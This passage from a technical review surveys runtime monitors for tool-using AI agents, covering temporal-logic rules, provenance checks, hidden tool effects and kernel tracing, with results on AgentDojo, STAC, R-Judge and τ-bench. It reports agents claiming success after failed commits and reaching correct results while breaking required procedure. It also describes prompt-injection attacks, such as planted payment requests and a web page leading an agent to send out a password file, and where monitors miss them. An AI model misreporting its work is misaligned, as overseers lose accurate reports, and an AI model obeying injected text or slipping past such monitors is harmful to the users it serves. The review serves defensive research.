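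The corrected list still includes "grant" as an approval word, so a tool named `grant_access` would count as an approval instead of a risky action. The generic rules do not fire on an R-Judge record in which an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without consent, but a rule written specifically for permanent access does.

To measure the effect of the labelling, Kekatos and colleagues classified 54 tools by hand and found that the keyword labels matched theirs for 87% of the tools. Under three alternative labellings, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and firing on benign runs ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. The labelling with the highest detection also fired most often on benign runs.

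### Detection without approvals

The detailed AgentDojo results are for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with no defence. The attacker succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs, and at least one rule fired on 1,354 (70.1%) of these successes. At least one rule also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is wide, from 22% to 38%.

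| Part of AgentDojo | Fires on successful attacks | Fires on harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The banking row shows what went wrong. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals at all, so *approved(a)* is false at every step and the rule for destructive actions reduces to

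∀a G ¬destructive(a)

or "never delete anything". In the same way, the financial rule becomes "never pay anyone", which catches nearly every theft and also most of the ordinary work of a bank agent. Kekatos and colleagues say themselves that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. They recommend the generic rules only for picking out runs for human review, since a gate that fired on 29% of harmless runs would stop too much legitimate work.

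GPT-4o was two years old when the study appeared, and newer agents may fall for different attacks. But the pattern does not seem limited to GPT-4o. Across the 22 models for which AgentDojo has undefended runs, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and benign firing from 16.7% to 34.8%.

In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one call. Kekatos and colleagues present this as evidence that the monitor could intervene in time. But the rules fire on any payment or email, so some of these early firings may be accidental, set off for example by a payment the user had asked for.

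On STAC, the rules fired on the final harmful call in 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%. Kekatos and colleagues checked this number with four monitors, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all four found 347 violations. Their agreement makes a programming error very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because all four monitors used the same labels. The study attributes the 136 misses to final actions outside the five classes, such as calendar changes and edits to spam rules. Chain 395 must be an exception, since it ends in a deletion.

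STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate to compare with its 71.8%. R-Judge has both safe and unsafe records, and the rules did poorly on it, firing on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

### Two transfers that differ in where the payee came from

Temporal logic is more useful when the trace contains earlier events it can refer to. Kekatos and colleagues describe two AgentDojo banking runs with the same three tool calls.

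| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | returns a supplier's invoice | returns an email with a planted request to pay a difference for March |
| `get_transactions` | lists the supplier's account among past payments | returns the same history |
| `send_money` | pays the supplier's account | pays an account that appears only in the email |

A rule about the last call alone cannot separate these runs unless it has a list of good accounts. A rule about provenance can, by asking where the account number came from:

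∀p G(transfer(p) → P known_payee(p))

The proposition *known_payee(p)* is true at a step where account *p* appears as the sender or recipient in structured account data. In the legitimate run, it is first true for the supplier's account at the second call, so the transfer satisfies the rule. In the attacked run, the attacker's account appears only in ordinary text, so *known_payee* is never true for that account and the monitor reports a violation at the third call.

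On GPT-4o's banking runs, replacing the generic financial rule with this one had the following effect. Each figure covers a single rule, so the figures differ from the banking row above, which combines all five.

| Rule | Fires on successful attacks | Fires on harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Never pay an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The fall from 44.0% to 24.0% is from 11 to 6 of only 25 harmless runs. To get a larger sample, Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from all the models. The payee rule removed 75 firings and added none, and they report a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²³ for this difference. But the payee rule only adds a condition for firing to the generic rule, so it could only remove firings, and an arbitrary extra condition would have passed the same test.

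The ratio of the detection rate to the benign firing rate is better evidence. It rose from 1.8 to 2.9, whereas removing firings at random would have left it about the same. A similar rule for email, which fires when the recipient has not appeared in a structured directory field, raised the ratio from 2.8 to 3.6 on the office tasks. The benign firing rate fell from 15.2% to 10.9%, and the detection rate fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

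The monitor could still raise a false alarm when a user pays a new supplier for the first time, which everyone has to do at some point. Kekatos and colleagues suggest asking for explicit confirmation of each new payee, but this can't be tested on AgentDojo, which has no confirmations.

A provenance rule is only as reliable as its record of where values came from, and untrusted text that the agent reads can corrupt that record. Kekatos and colleagues therefore tightened the definition so that a payee counts as known only if the account number was returned by a lookup the agent had made. This removed the problem in every case they tested, without changing detection or how often the rule fired on benign runs. The tighter definition offers no protection if the lookup tool itself is compromised. The two definitions give identical results on ordinary recorded runs, so only a test with deliberate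 tampering can show which one is sound.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) takes the idea further with a system that reads email addresses and account numbers from the typed fields of the objects that read-only tools return, before those objects become text for the model. In live AgentDojo runs with three models, the benchmark's standard attack never redirected an action to an attacker's target. The guarantee assumes that attackers can write free text but cannot fill in the typed fields, so it too depends on trustworthy tools.

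### A trusted source and the wrong person

A value can come from a trustworthy source and still be wrong. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory, a trusted source, and picks the legal team's address. No attacker is involved. The payee rule misses the same kind of error. An agent that pays the plumber's bill to the electrician satisfies the rule if the bank has paid the electrician before.

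To measure this, Ameur and colleagues built 50 cases in which the wrong value came from trusted material. A check of provenance alone let all 50 through. Their own system, IntentFlow, also compares each recipient, file path or server address with what the user authorised, and it stopped all 50 without blocking any of 50 harmless counterparts. In temporal logic this would mean adding a proposition *requested(p)*:

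∀p G(transfer(p) → P requested(p))

The difficult step is then the labelling, which requires working out from the user's sentence who "my manager" is. IntentFlow uses a hand-made directory of such phrases, and in the main tests the researchers supplied the correct reading of each request. A simpler check, which required the value to appear word for word in the request, also stopped all 50 wrong values, but it rejected 16 of the 50 harmless tasks because the user had referred to a person or a server indirectly. IntentFlow also had trouble with indirect references. On a separate set of requests involving server addresses, it completed only 14 of 30 harmless ones when it could not ask the user to confirm.

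### Why the approvals are missing

The approval rules failed on AgentDojo because approvals were missing, so Kekatos and colleagues counted how often each fact appears in the three collections. These figures are shares of runs or records.

| Fact | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
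| Clock time | none | none | none |
| State before and after | none | none | none |
| Whether the action is reversible | none | none | none |

Better parsing would not help much. An AgentDojo run contains exactly one user message, which states the task before the agent does anything, so the user never gets a turn to approve a proposed action. STAC chains average 2.6 user turns, and a search of the user's messages finds permission-like wording in 8% to 15% of chains, depending on how strict the search is. But the wording comes before the harmful step, where it could have affected the verdict, in only 3 of the 483 chains.

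As a control, Kekatos and colleagues ran the same count on 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's customer-service policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing anything. They found permission from the user before the change in 1,039 runs (52.5%). About 11% of the runs contain no change, so the rate among runs that needed permission is about 59%. Across all runs, the rate was higher for GPT-4o (58.0% on airline tasks and 65.4% on retail tasks) than for Claude (46.5% and 47.4%).

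Approvals are therefore common in agent traces when a user is present to give them. However, they appear in the conversation, and none of τ-bench's 26 tools records one, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss all 1,039 approvals. For this reason, Kamath and colleagues had to add a confirmation tool for Agent-C. The drawback is that the agent reports its own permission. Reading the user's messages avoids this but requires a labeller or a set of text patterns. τ-bench also has no attack labels, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks an approval rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the most useful new collection would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks, which seems right.

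The missing clock times are an equally firm limit. Without them, nobody can replay a rule such as

∀o G(export(o) → P≤24h consent(o))

on any of the three collections. The metric part of MFOTL, which is the main reason to choose it over simpler first-order logics, played no part in the results above. Kekatos and colleagues demonstrated it on logs that they wrote themselves. In one, a user consents at hour 0, and the agent exports data at hours 12 and 48. The monitor passes the first export and reports the second, although the two calls are identical. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces that they generated to match their timed and smart-building rules. This confirms that the monitor computes time windows correctly, but it is no evidence about how often agents break such rules.

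### A trace with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. The table groups the fields by the kind of rule that needs them, with examples from the shop.

| Fields | What a rule could then say |
|---|---|
| tool, action, actor | the support agent may not issue refunds above its authority |
| object, recipient | the refund must be for the approved order |
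| source, trust_domain | the account number must come from the shop's own records |
| approval_id, session_id | this approval must belong to this refund, in this session |
| timestamp | the approval must be less than 24 hours old |
| state_before, state_after | the refund may change the ledger and nothing else |

Most of these fields are easy to record when the tool runs. In an experiment that revealed the fields step by step, the ratio of detection to benign firing rose from 1.8 to 2.9, and the whole increase came from revealing the recipient's identity. Rules that needed approvals or times could not be evaluated because none of the 1,545 banking runs contained either.

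A field is useful only if something reliable fills it. If the agent writes its own approval_id, the monitor again depends on the agent to report approvals correctly. The two state fields hold only the state that somebody decided to record, so a monitor that reads them would probably still miss run C, in which the refund tool sends a customer's address to another company. None of the twelve fields holds the wording of an email or a reply.

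### ContrAgent on the same collections

Xiao and colleagues also replayed ContrAgent's contracts on AgentDojo and R-Judge, with apparently much better results. On AgentDojo, pooled over 22 models, the contracts reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless tasks. On R-Judge, their F1 score was 91.8%, where F1 combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The next table compares these results with those of the generic rules, expressed in the same terms as far as possible.

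| Measure | Generic rules | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks caught | 70.1% | 71% |
| AgentDojo: false alarms on harmless runs | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| R-Judge: unsafe records caught | 23.6% | 87.0% |
| R-Judge: alarms that were correct | 62% | 97.0% |

The AgentDojo columns cover different sets of models and attacks, so small differences between them mean little. ContrAgent caught about the same share of attacks as the generic rules. Its advantage on AgentDojo is that it hardly ever blocked a harmless task, largely because of the information that went into its contracts.

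ContrAgent's AgentDojo contracts also use provenance. They treat a value as untrusted if a tool's output introduced it and the user had not mentioned it. They block a call that changes something if its target is untrusted and outside the task's legitimate set. Xiao and colleagues took this set from the suite's default environment and each task's reference solution, which lists the changes a correct run should make. If the task is to pay an invoice, the reference solution contains the right account, so the monitor has the correct payee before the agent starts.

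The contracts contain no information about the attacks, so the replay is a fair test of whether the logic works. But a bank has no reference solution for its customers' future requests. It would have to build the legitimate set from an address book or past payments, and would then face the false alarms about new payees that Kekatos and colleagues found. Their 24%, though based on 25 runs, is probably a better guide to a first deployment than ContrAgent's 0.8%.

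Xiao and colleagues also tried contracts mined from recordings of the attacks, and these contracts lowered the attack success rate to 1.7%. They scored the contracts on the same attacks, and describe the result as only a diagnostic.

ContrAgent's contracts for R-Judge came from the benchmark's own taxonomy of risks, while the generic rules came from common English verbs, without considering how R-Judge defines unsafe behavior. ContrAgent also has a richer event alphabet, with predicates that match text patterns in arguments, results and the model's output, whereas the generic labelling keeps only the tool's name. Both differences favor ContrAgent, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

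An F1 of 91.8% is higher than R-Judge's human baseline (roughly 89%) and GPT-4o as a judge (74.4%). It shows that somebody who knows a benchmark's categories can write deterministic rules that recover most of its labels. A company writing contracts for its own agent could expect a similar result only if its list of risks were as complete as the benchmark's. Testing contracts fixed in advance on a second labelled collection would show how much of the score carries over.

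### Harm in what the agent writes

According to Xiao and colleagues, 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from the user's task. Others got it to repeat something the attacker wanted in its reply, such as a false statement or a recommendation. If the 82% applies to the pooled result, these attacks make up about 4.3 of the original 18.0 percentage points, or almost a quarter of all successful attacks. A monitor that acts only on tool calls would miss them no matter how good its rules were. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call, but the arguments were legitimate values, much as in the email to the legal team.

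A permitted call can also contain harmful text. Suppose the shop's agent emails a customer after a refund. In one run the email confirms the amount, and in another it tells the customer to "verify" their password on an outside website. The tool and the recipient are the same in both runs, so a monitor whose propositions cover only those gives both runs the same verdict.

Ameur and colleagues measured this gap. Of 200 constructed attacks, 134 changed a recipient, file path or similar argument, and IntentFlow stopped them all. Another 32 changed the content of a message, file or calendar entry, and 24 of these succeeded, including all those on email subjects, event descriptions and file contents. The 8 it stopped changed the date of an event, which has a fixed format that a program can check. IntentFlow's attack success rate of 12.0% therefore depends on how many content attacks the benchmark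 contains. Lim and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee, including false text in the agent's final answer.

R-Judge suggests that harm of this kind is common. Kekatos and colleagues say their rules had a low detection rate there because most of its unsafe cases consist of leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice. About 29% of the cases in STAC belong to types in which the harm lies in the meaning of the text, and the rules fire on these only if the agent also sends the text somewhere. ContrAgent's high score on R-Judge shows that rules fitted to the benchmark can still catch many such records, perhaps because text patterns or typical sequences of calls accompany them. Xiao and colleagues say that the harm in the unsafe records it missed also lay in the meaning of the text, and that harm in free text needs a separate check of the content. In practice, this check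 requires another language model, with the same risk of misreading as MENTOR's labeller.

### Right result, wrong procedure

ContrAgent's third replay used τ²-bench, which scores a customer-service agent on whether the database ends up in the right state. An agent can pass while breaking the shop's procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success".

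Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs of four models from 2025 against contracts built from the benchmark's policy documents. They report how often an agent succeeded in all four attempts at a task, and how often it did so without breaking a rule in any of them. The middle column for Claude 3.7 leaves out one rule, as explained below.

| Domain | Claude 3.7: right result | without violation, one rule left out | without violation | GPT-4.1: right result | without violation |
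|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 59% | 0% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 26% | 0% | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Telecom | 25.4% | 19% | 0% | 19.3% | 12.3% |

Claude 3.7's zeros come from the policies' rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which it broke in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. When that rule is not counted, nearly all of its reliable successes in retail are free of violations. Other violations seem more serious. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

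Studies using other methods have also found agents that reached the right result without following the required procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge recorded τ²-bench runs against them. Xiao and colleagues report that 83% of the Claude runs with a perfect score broke at least one procedural rule. In one of these runs, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings, but four times it wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call. It also told the customer that the new itinerary "makes more sense", which violates a rule against subjective comments. A language-model judge can catch that remark, which a text pattern would probably miss, but the judge may give a different verdict the next time.

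In *PolicyGuide* (2026), two researchers separately wrote down the procedure for the telecom tasks by hand, then reconciled their versions. Their list includes identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it, and obtaining consent. The paper reports that an ordinary agent achieved the right result and passed every applicable check in only 17.5% of 160 runs. Its proposed system, which guides the agent through the whole procedure, reached 56.2%.

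ContrAgent's replay counts a run as "without violation" if it breaks none of 37 policy rules. Xiao and colleagues kept only the rules that a monitor can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that need facts from the benchmark's database. A run "without violation" can therefore still break an omitted rule. Agent-C's check that the customer owns the order is an example of a rule that needs such facts, since it depends on a query to the shop's database.

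## Measurements inside tools: what a call does beyond its name and arguments

A tool-call monitor reads the request the agent wrote and, in some systems, the result. Between the two, several programs handle the request, and any of them may change it. The tool may also do things that appear in neither the request nor the result. Researchers have measured both problems by recording what programs received, reading tools' source code and comparing databases.

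### From the agent's text to the running program

Suppose a coding agent uses a shell tool to run `git commit`, which saves a version of the code, with a message that contains a quoted word. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the route of such a command into five hops. At each hop, one program writes the command out and another parses it.

| Step | What happens | In the monitor's trace? |
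|---|---|---|
| Agent's text | the model writes the tool's name and the command | yes |
| 1. Tool serialisation | the harness, the program that runs the agent, packs the arguments for transport | no |
| 2. Host wrapper | a wrapper passes the command to a shell, often with text of its own around it | no |
| 3. Shell parse | the shell splits the text into commands and words | no |
| 4. Process interface | the operating system hands the words to `git` | no |
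| 5. Target parser | `git` interprets the words | no |
| Execution | `git` changes the repository | no |
| Result | output and error messages return to the agent | yes |

Let *a* be the action that the agent's text denotes under the tool's description, and *rᵢ* the action that the receiver at hop *i* reads. The call has intent-execution correspondence if

rᵢ = a for every hop i

The first divergence is the first hop at which the two differ. Yang and colleagues call a change silent if the result contains no error flag and no message about parsing or quoting. "Intent" here means the agent's text, not the user's goal, so a wrong command that runs exactly as written still corresponds to it.

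A gate's check of an argument applies to the executed action only if the argument arrives unchanged. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies checks that run before an action, explicitly makes this assumption and calls it "a faithful executor".

### Observing a call without running it

Yang and colleagues replayed the recorded commands without executing them, because running them again could repeat effects such as deleting a file. They launched each command as the harness does and replaced only the program that would have executed it with a probe that reports what it received. They then parsed the agent's text and the text the probe received with the replaced program's parser, and compared the results.

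Comparing the two texts directly would not work, because different texts can mean the same thing. In the Bash shell, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` denote the same word. Text comparison wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged pairs, while the parser-based method matched the reference label on all 115 pairs in a hand-labelled sample.

### How often calls changed

The main collection contains 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions. Six developers at one company ran the sessions on Windows with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Yang and colleagues report their rates for "exposed" calls, whose text contains something fragile, such as paired backslashes, an embedded block of text or quoted arguments.

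| Calls | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All exposed calls in the main collection | 1,199 of 11,982 | 10.0% |
| – through Claude Code's Bash tool | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| – through PowerShell, a Windows shell | 297 of 4,491 | 6.6% |
| Exposed Windows calls of two outside developers | 7 of 657 | 1.1% |
| Linux calls that pass the command to the shell as an argument | 0 of 167,005 | 0% |

The 10.0% therefore applies to a selected quarter of the shell calls at one company, and amounts to about 2.5% of all its shell calls. The outside developers' rate was much lower. On Linux, calls changed only where the harness reworked the text before Bash parsed it, for instance by typing it into a terminal. However, the replay used the shortest wrapper each harness generates, and longer ones broke more calls, so the main figure is a lower bound for those sessions.

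Many of the changes were not visible in the result. Claude Code's Bash tool merged pairs of backslashes in 663 calls that ran, and 535 of these (80.7%) returned no error. However, when the wrapper cut a long command short, the call failed with an error message.

In one of the tests, thirteen models each tried three times to make a commit with a quoted message, using a Windows launch that loses quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the intended message reached the repository in only 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent claimed success after failing. A monitor with the rule "every commit message names a ticket" would have checked the message in the agent's command, not the text in the repository.

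A lost quotation mark probably breaks a command more often than it turns a permitted action into a forbidden one. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often a change would alter the verdict on a rule, which someone installing a monitor would most want to know. They did show that the changes are hard to diagnose from a trace. A language model given the recorded runs attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent, whereas the reference labels attributed 56 to the path.

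### Repairing the path

Yang and colleagues' repair system, INTACT, sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop does not parse, for example by writing the command to a file that the shell then reads. If no such channel exists, INTACT refuses the call and tells the agent why.

The test used pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text, where only one version triggers a change on the path. In 173 pairs, the path had changed a call and the agent had passed only the harmless version. With the hop repaired and the agent's recorded actions held fixed, the failed version passed in 137 of these pairs (79.2%). As a control, the same repair was applied to 187 failures without a changed call, and none passed. In most of the remaining 36 pairs, the agent had failed at an action that no hop changed, or had given up after a misleading error message.

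In the last three weeks of the company's sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed. The median delay was 4 milliseconds, though other versions add delays of up to 396 milliseconds. The repair also causes some calls to be refused, because one Windows launch cannot carry multi-line commands.

INTACT makes propositions about arguments accurately describe what the program receives, though it does not allow any new formulas to be written. Yang and colleagues point out that the gate must still check the agent's original text, because the rerouted command only tells the shell to read a file.

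### Effects that no argument mentions

A tool called with the right arguments can still do more than its interface suggests. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, list three kinds of hidden effect: a call may read additional resources, send data to another service, or schedule an action for later. Run C is an example of the second kind, since the shop's `refund` tool sends the customer's address to an outside company. A tool can also acquire such an effect in an update that leaves its name and arguments unchanged.

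Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how common such tools are. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard through which programs called servers offer tools to agents. For each tool they compare the claimed functions Φ and effects Ψ with the actual ones. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_actual or Ψ_actual ⊄ Ψ_claim

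The second condition holds if the code does at least one thing that the description omits. In their example, a tool described as a weather query also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had harmless reasons, but a trace of calls and results would show only a request for the weather.

One study extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. A program collected the code behind each tool, and a language model compared it with the tool's description. To reduce the influence of wording, the model was asked both whether the two were consistent and whether they were inconsistent, and a further prompt resolved conflicting answers. This process found 1,907 inconsistent tools (9.93%). Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of these, or about 470 tools, which is 2.5% of all the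 tools extracted.

The true number of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues report that their checker found 97.5% of the inconsistent tools in a hand-labelled sample, but the checker had already flagged half of the tools in that sample. Among 200 tools it had passed, reviewers found 5 inconsistent ones. At that rate, it would have missed almost 400 of the roughly 15,000 tools it passed in the full collection, and its detection rate would be nearer 83%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five cases.

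The most common inconsistency, at 35.4%, was a tool described as doing more than its code does. This matters for rules that require one event to occur before another. If a shop's `check_fraud` tool returns without checking anything, the trace still contains *check_fraud*, and the monitor treats the condition for a refund as satisfied.

### One name for many effects

A shell tool raises a related problem even when its description is accurate. The agent can use it to read a file, run tests, delete a directory or send data, all under the same tool name. The designer can add propositions about the command text, but the text may name only a script that the agent wrote earlier. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that the application's trace may omit what such scripts and their child processes do.

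This affects ordinary rules for coding agents. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. They judged that 83% concern something observable in the computer system, and that 16% depend on the order of events or the flow of data between them. A typical example is "run the tests before committing":

G(commit → P tests_passed)

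With a shell tool, neither proposition corresponds to a tool name. Only about a quarter of the observable rules specify every command and path they need. For the others, somebody has to work out, for example, which command runs "the tests" in the project.

### Success without an error message

The result of a call often shows very little about what the tool did. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench with GPT-4o mini. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. They call these silent wrong-state failures.

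Many of the airline's tools execute any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for example, may check only that a reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. A successful return then shows that the reservation existed and the code finished without an error, but not that the fare allowed cancellation, that the customer told the truth, or that the tool changed nothing else.

The 78% covers every failed run that ended with a wrong database and no error, so besides broken rules it presumably includes runs in which the agent left out a required change or changed the wrong record.

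Reddy and colleagues then added four gates that read the database before each change, much like Agent-C's state queries. The cancellation gate enforces

∀r G(cancel(r) → eligible(r))

and computes *eligible* from the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A second set of runs with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has replicated that result.

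Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation gate. Across the audited runs it blocked 161 calls, none of which appear in the benchmark's reference solutions. A gate for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, but only 2 of those calls were wrong. Both gates read the same database, so access to the state does not help if the rule is badly encoded.

In the retail tasks, by contrast, the tools already refuse many forbidden requests with an error, and extra gates brought no improvement. A company that controls its tools can therefore often put the check inside the tool. It still needs an outside monitor for rules about the order of calls to different tools.

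### Observing the operating system

For tools that run on the company's own computers, a monitor can read events from the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system by the lead researcher of ActPlane, does this for agents. It uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight records both the messages between the agent and its language model, which it reads at the point of encryption or decryption, and kernel events such as starting a program, opening a file or making a network connection.

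It joins the streams by tracing each process back to the agent that started it, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matching file names, addresses and commands in the response with those in the kernel events. A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behavior.

In three tasks with Claude Code, the system added little time.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
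|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%, but each figure comes from only three runs. A language model's response time can easily vary by a second, so the differences between tasks may be noise.

Zheng and colleagues also describe three cases. In the first, an agent building a program followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent the computer's password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the actions as inconsistent with the task. In the second case, an agent kept retrying a failing web search. In the third, six cooperating agents delayed one another by locking the same files. The cases show that the combined record can contain information that a tool-call trace lacks,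 but they provide no detection or false-alarm rate.

With kernel events in the alphabet, a designer can write rules about effects inside a shell call:

G(outside_connection → ¬P read_password_file)

The rule about tests can also become stricter. As it stands, an agent could run the tests, edit the code and then commit. The operator "since", written φ S ψ, means that ψ held now or at some earlier step and φ has held at every step after that. With it, the rule becomes

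G(commit → (¬edit S tests_passed))

so any edit makes a new test run necessary. ActPlane enforces rules of this general kind in the kernel, such as blocking a commit unless a test program has exited successfully. It added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and up to 8.4% when compiling an operating-system kernel.

However, kernel events reveal little about what an action means. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for such controls, notes that the kernel registers a connection or a write, but not that an email is being sent. ActPlane does not inspect what files contain, and a rule that names one program does not cover a different program with the same effect. If a tool runs on another company's servers, the local kernel shows only the connection to that company.

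### Effect contracts

An effect contract is a description of everything a tool may do. In Zhou and Zhang's proposal, it lists the resources a call may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make to other systems. A gate can compare this list with the policy before the tool runs. Their condition for preserving a policy P is

α(E) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where E contains the effects that the installed controls allow, α translates them into the policy's vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ contains the effects that the policy permits. Suppose a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the agent's credential says only "may send mail". Then E includes sending the summary to Bob, which the policy does not permit, so the condition fails even though the credential is valid.

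Several designs already use rules about effects. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* defines a finite set of effect classes, called an effect alphabet, and each event also includes its parameters, a time and the agent's identity. In *Agenra* (2026), a sending tool is declared with the effect `message.send(recipient)`, and the monitor checks the actual address. A message to two people counts as two effects toward any limit on messages. *ETAS* (2026) builds effects into a programming language, with finite-state monitors that read requested effects instead of tool names.

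For the shop, an accurate contract for the `refund` tool in run C would list the transfer of the customer's address. The labelling could then set *may_disclose(c)* for customer *c* before the refund, and the shop could enforce

∀c G(may_disclose(c) → P consent(c))

This distinguishes run C from run A as long as the contract for run A's tool does not list the transfer. If a single tool sends the address only sometimes, its contract has to list the transfer as possible on every call, so when a customer has not consented, the gate also blocks refunds that would not have sent the address.

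A contract that lists an effect the tool never has causes unnecessary blocks, and one that omits an effect causes the monitor to miss violations. Somebody also has to review the contract whenever the tool changes. A checker like the one Shi and colleagues built could help if the source code is available, although, as *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) observes, either the text or the code may be at fault when they disagree. For services that outsiders cannot inspect, Zhou and Zhang suggest trial runs in an isolated environment, tracking outgoing data and marking uncertain effects as uncertain.

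### Comparing states before and after

A comparison of stored data shows what changed without relying on a description of the tool. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for office software, records the state S₀ before a task and S₁ after it, and lists every record that was added, deleted or updated. Each task specifies the changes it expects, and any other change makes the agent fail. A list of this kind would relax the shop's overly strict rule "refund this order and change nothing else":

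∀x ∀y G(refund(x) ∧ changed(y) → permitted(x, y))

where *permitted(x, y)* covers the ledger entry and the customer's balance. To evaluate the formula at each step, the shop would have to compare the data around every refund and not only at the end of the session.

Agent-Diff works in an isolated copy of the software, where nothing else is happening. In a live shop, another employee might update a record during the refund, and the comparison would attribute that change to the agent. The state may also be spread over several systems. *Planarian* (2026), which studies how to save and restore an agent's environment, says that state management has to cover local and remote data and keep them consistent. A comparison also comes too late to prevent the change, and it misses data that the tool read or sent elsewhere without changing it.

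A cheaper check looks only for the intended change. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives each tool a read-only test that runs after the call and returns true, false or unknown. The third answer is necessary because some services accept a request before the new data become visible. The shop could then require

∀x G(refund(x) → F in_ledger(x))

and would learn that a refund reached the ledger, but not what else the tool did.

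The remedies differ most clearly on the disclosure in run C. The next table considers three places from which the customer's address might leave.

| The address leaves from | Operating-system events | Effect contract | State comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shop's own `refund` tool | a connection to the outside company | the disclosure, if listed | nothing |
| a remote payment provider | only the connection to the provider | the disclosure, if the provider lists it | nothing |
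| a job that the tool schedules for midnight | a later connection that is hard to link to the refund | the disclosure, if listed | the new job, if the comparison covers the schedule |

In the second row, the shop has to rely on the provider's own account. A signed, tamper-evident record would at least show that nobody had altered this account afterwards, but few works report such protection, according to a review of 71 works on agent traces and related methods by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *From Agent Traces to Trust*.

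## Studies of effects between calls, after calls and across agents

Suppose the shop's agent calls `refund` for $50 on order 1 and the call times out. The agent repeats the call with the same arguments, and this time the tool returns "refunded". The trace contains two calls, but the customer may have received one payment or two.

| What happened to the first request | Refund calls in the trace | Payments |
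|---|---|---|
| It never reached the payment service | 2 | 1 |
| The service paid, but its answer never arrived | 2 | 2 |
| The service paid, and recognised the second call as a repeat | 2 | 1 |

A monitor for the rule "refund each order at most once" has no good way to count refunds. If it counts calls, it reports a violation in all three cases. A gate using that count would block the retry and leave the customer in the first row without a refund. If the monitor counts results that contain the word "refunded", it passes all three cases.

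### What agents do after a timeout

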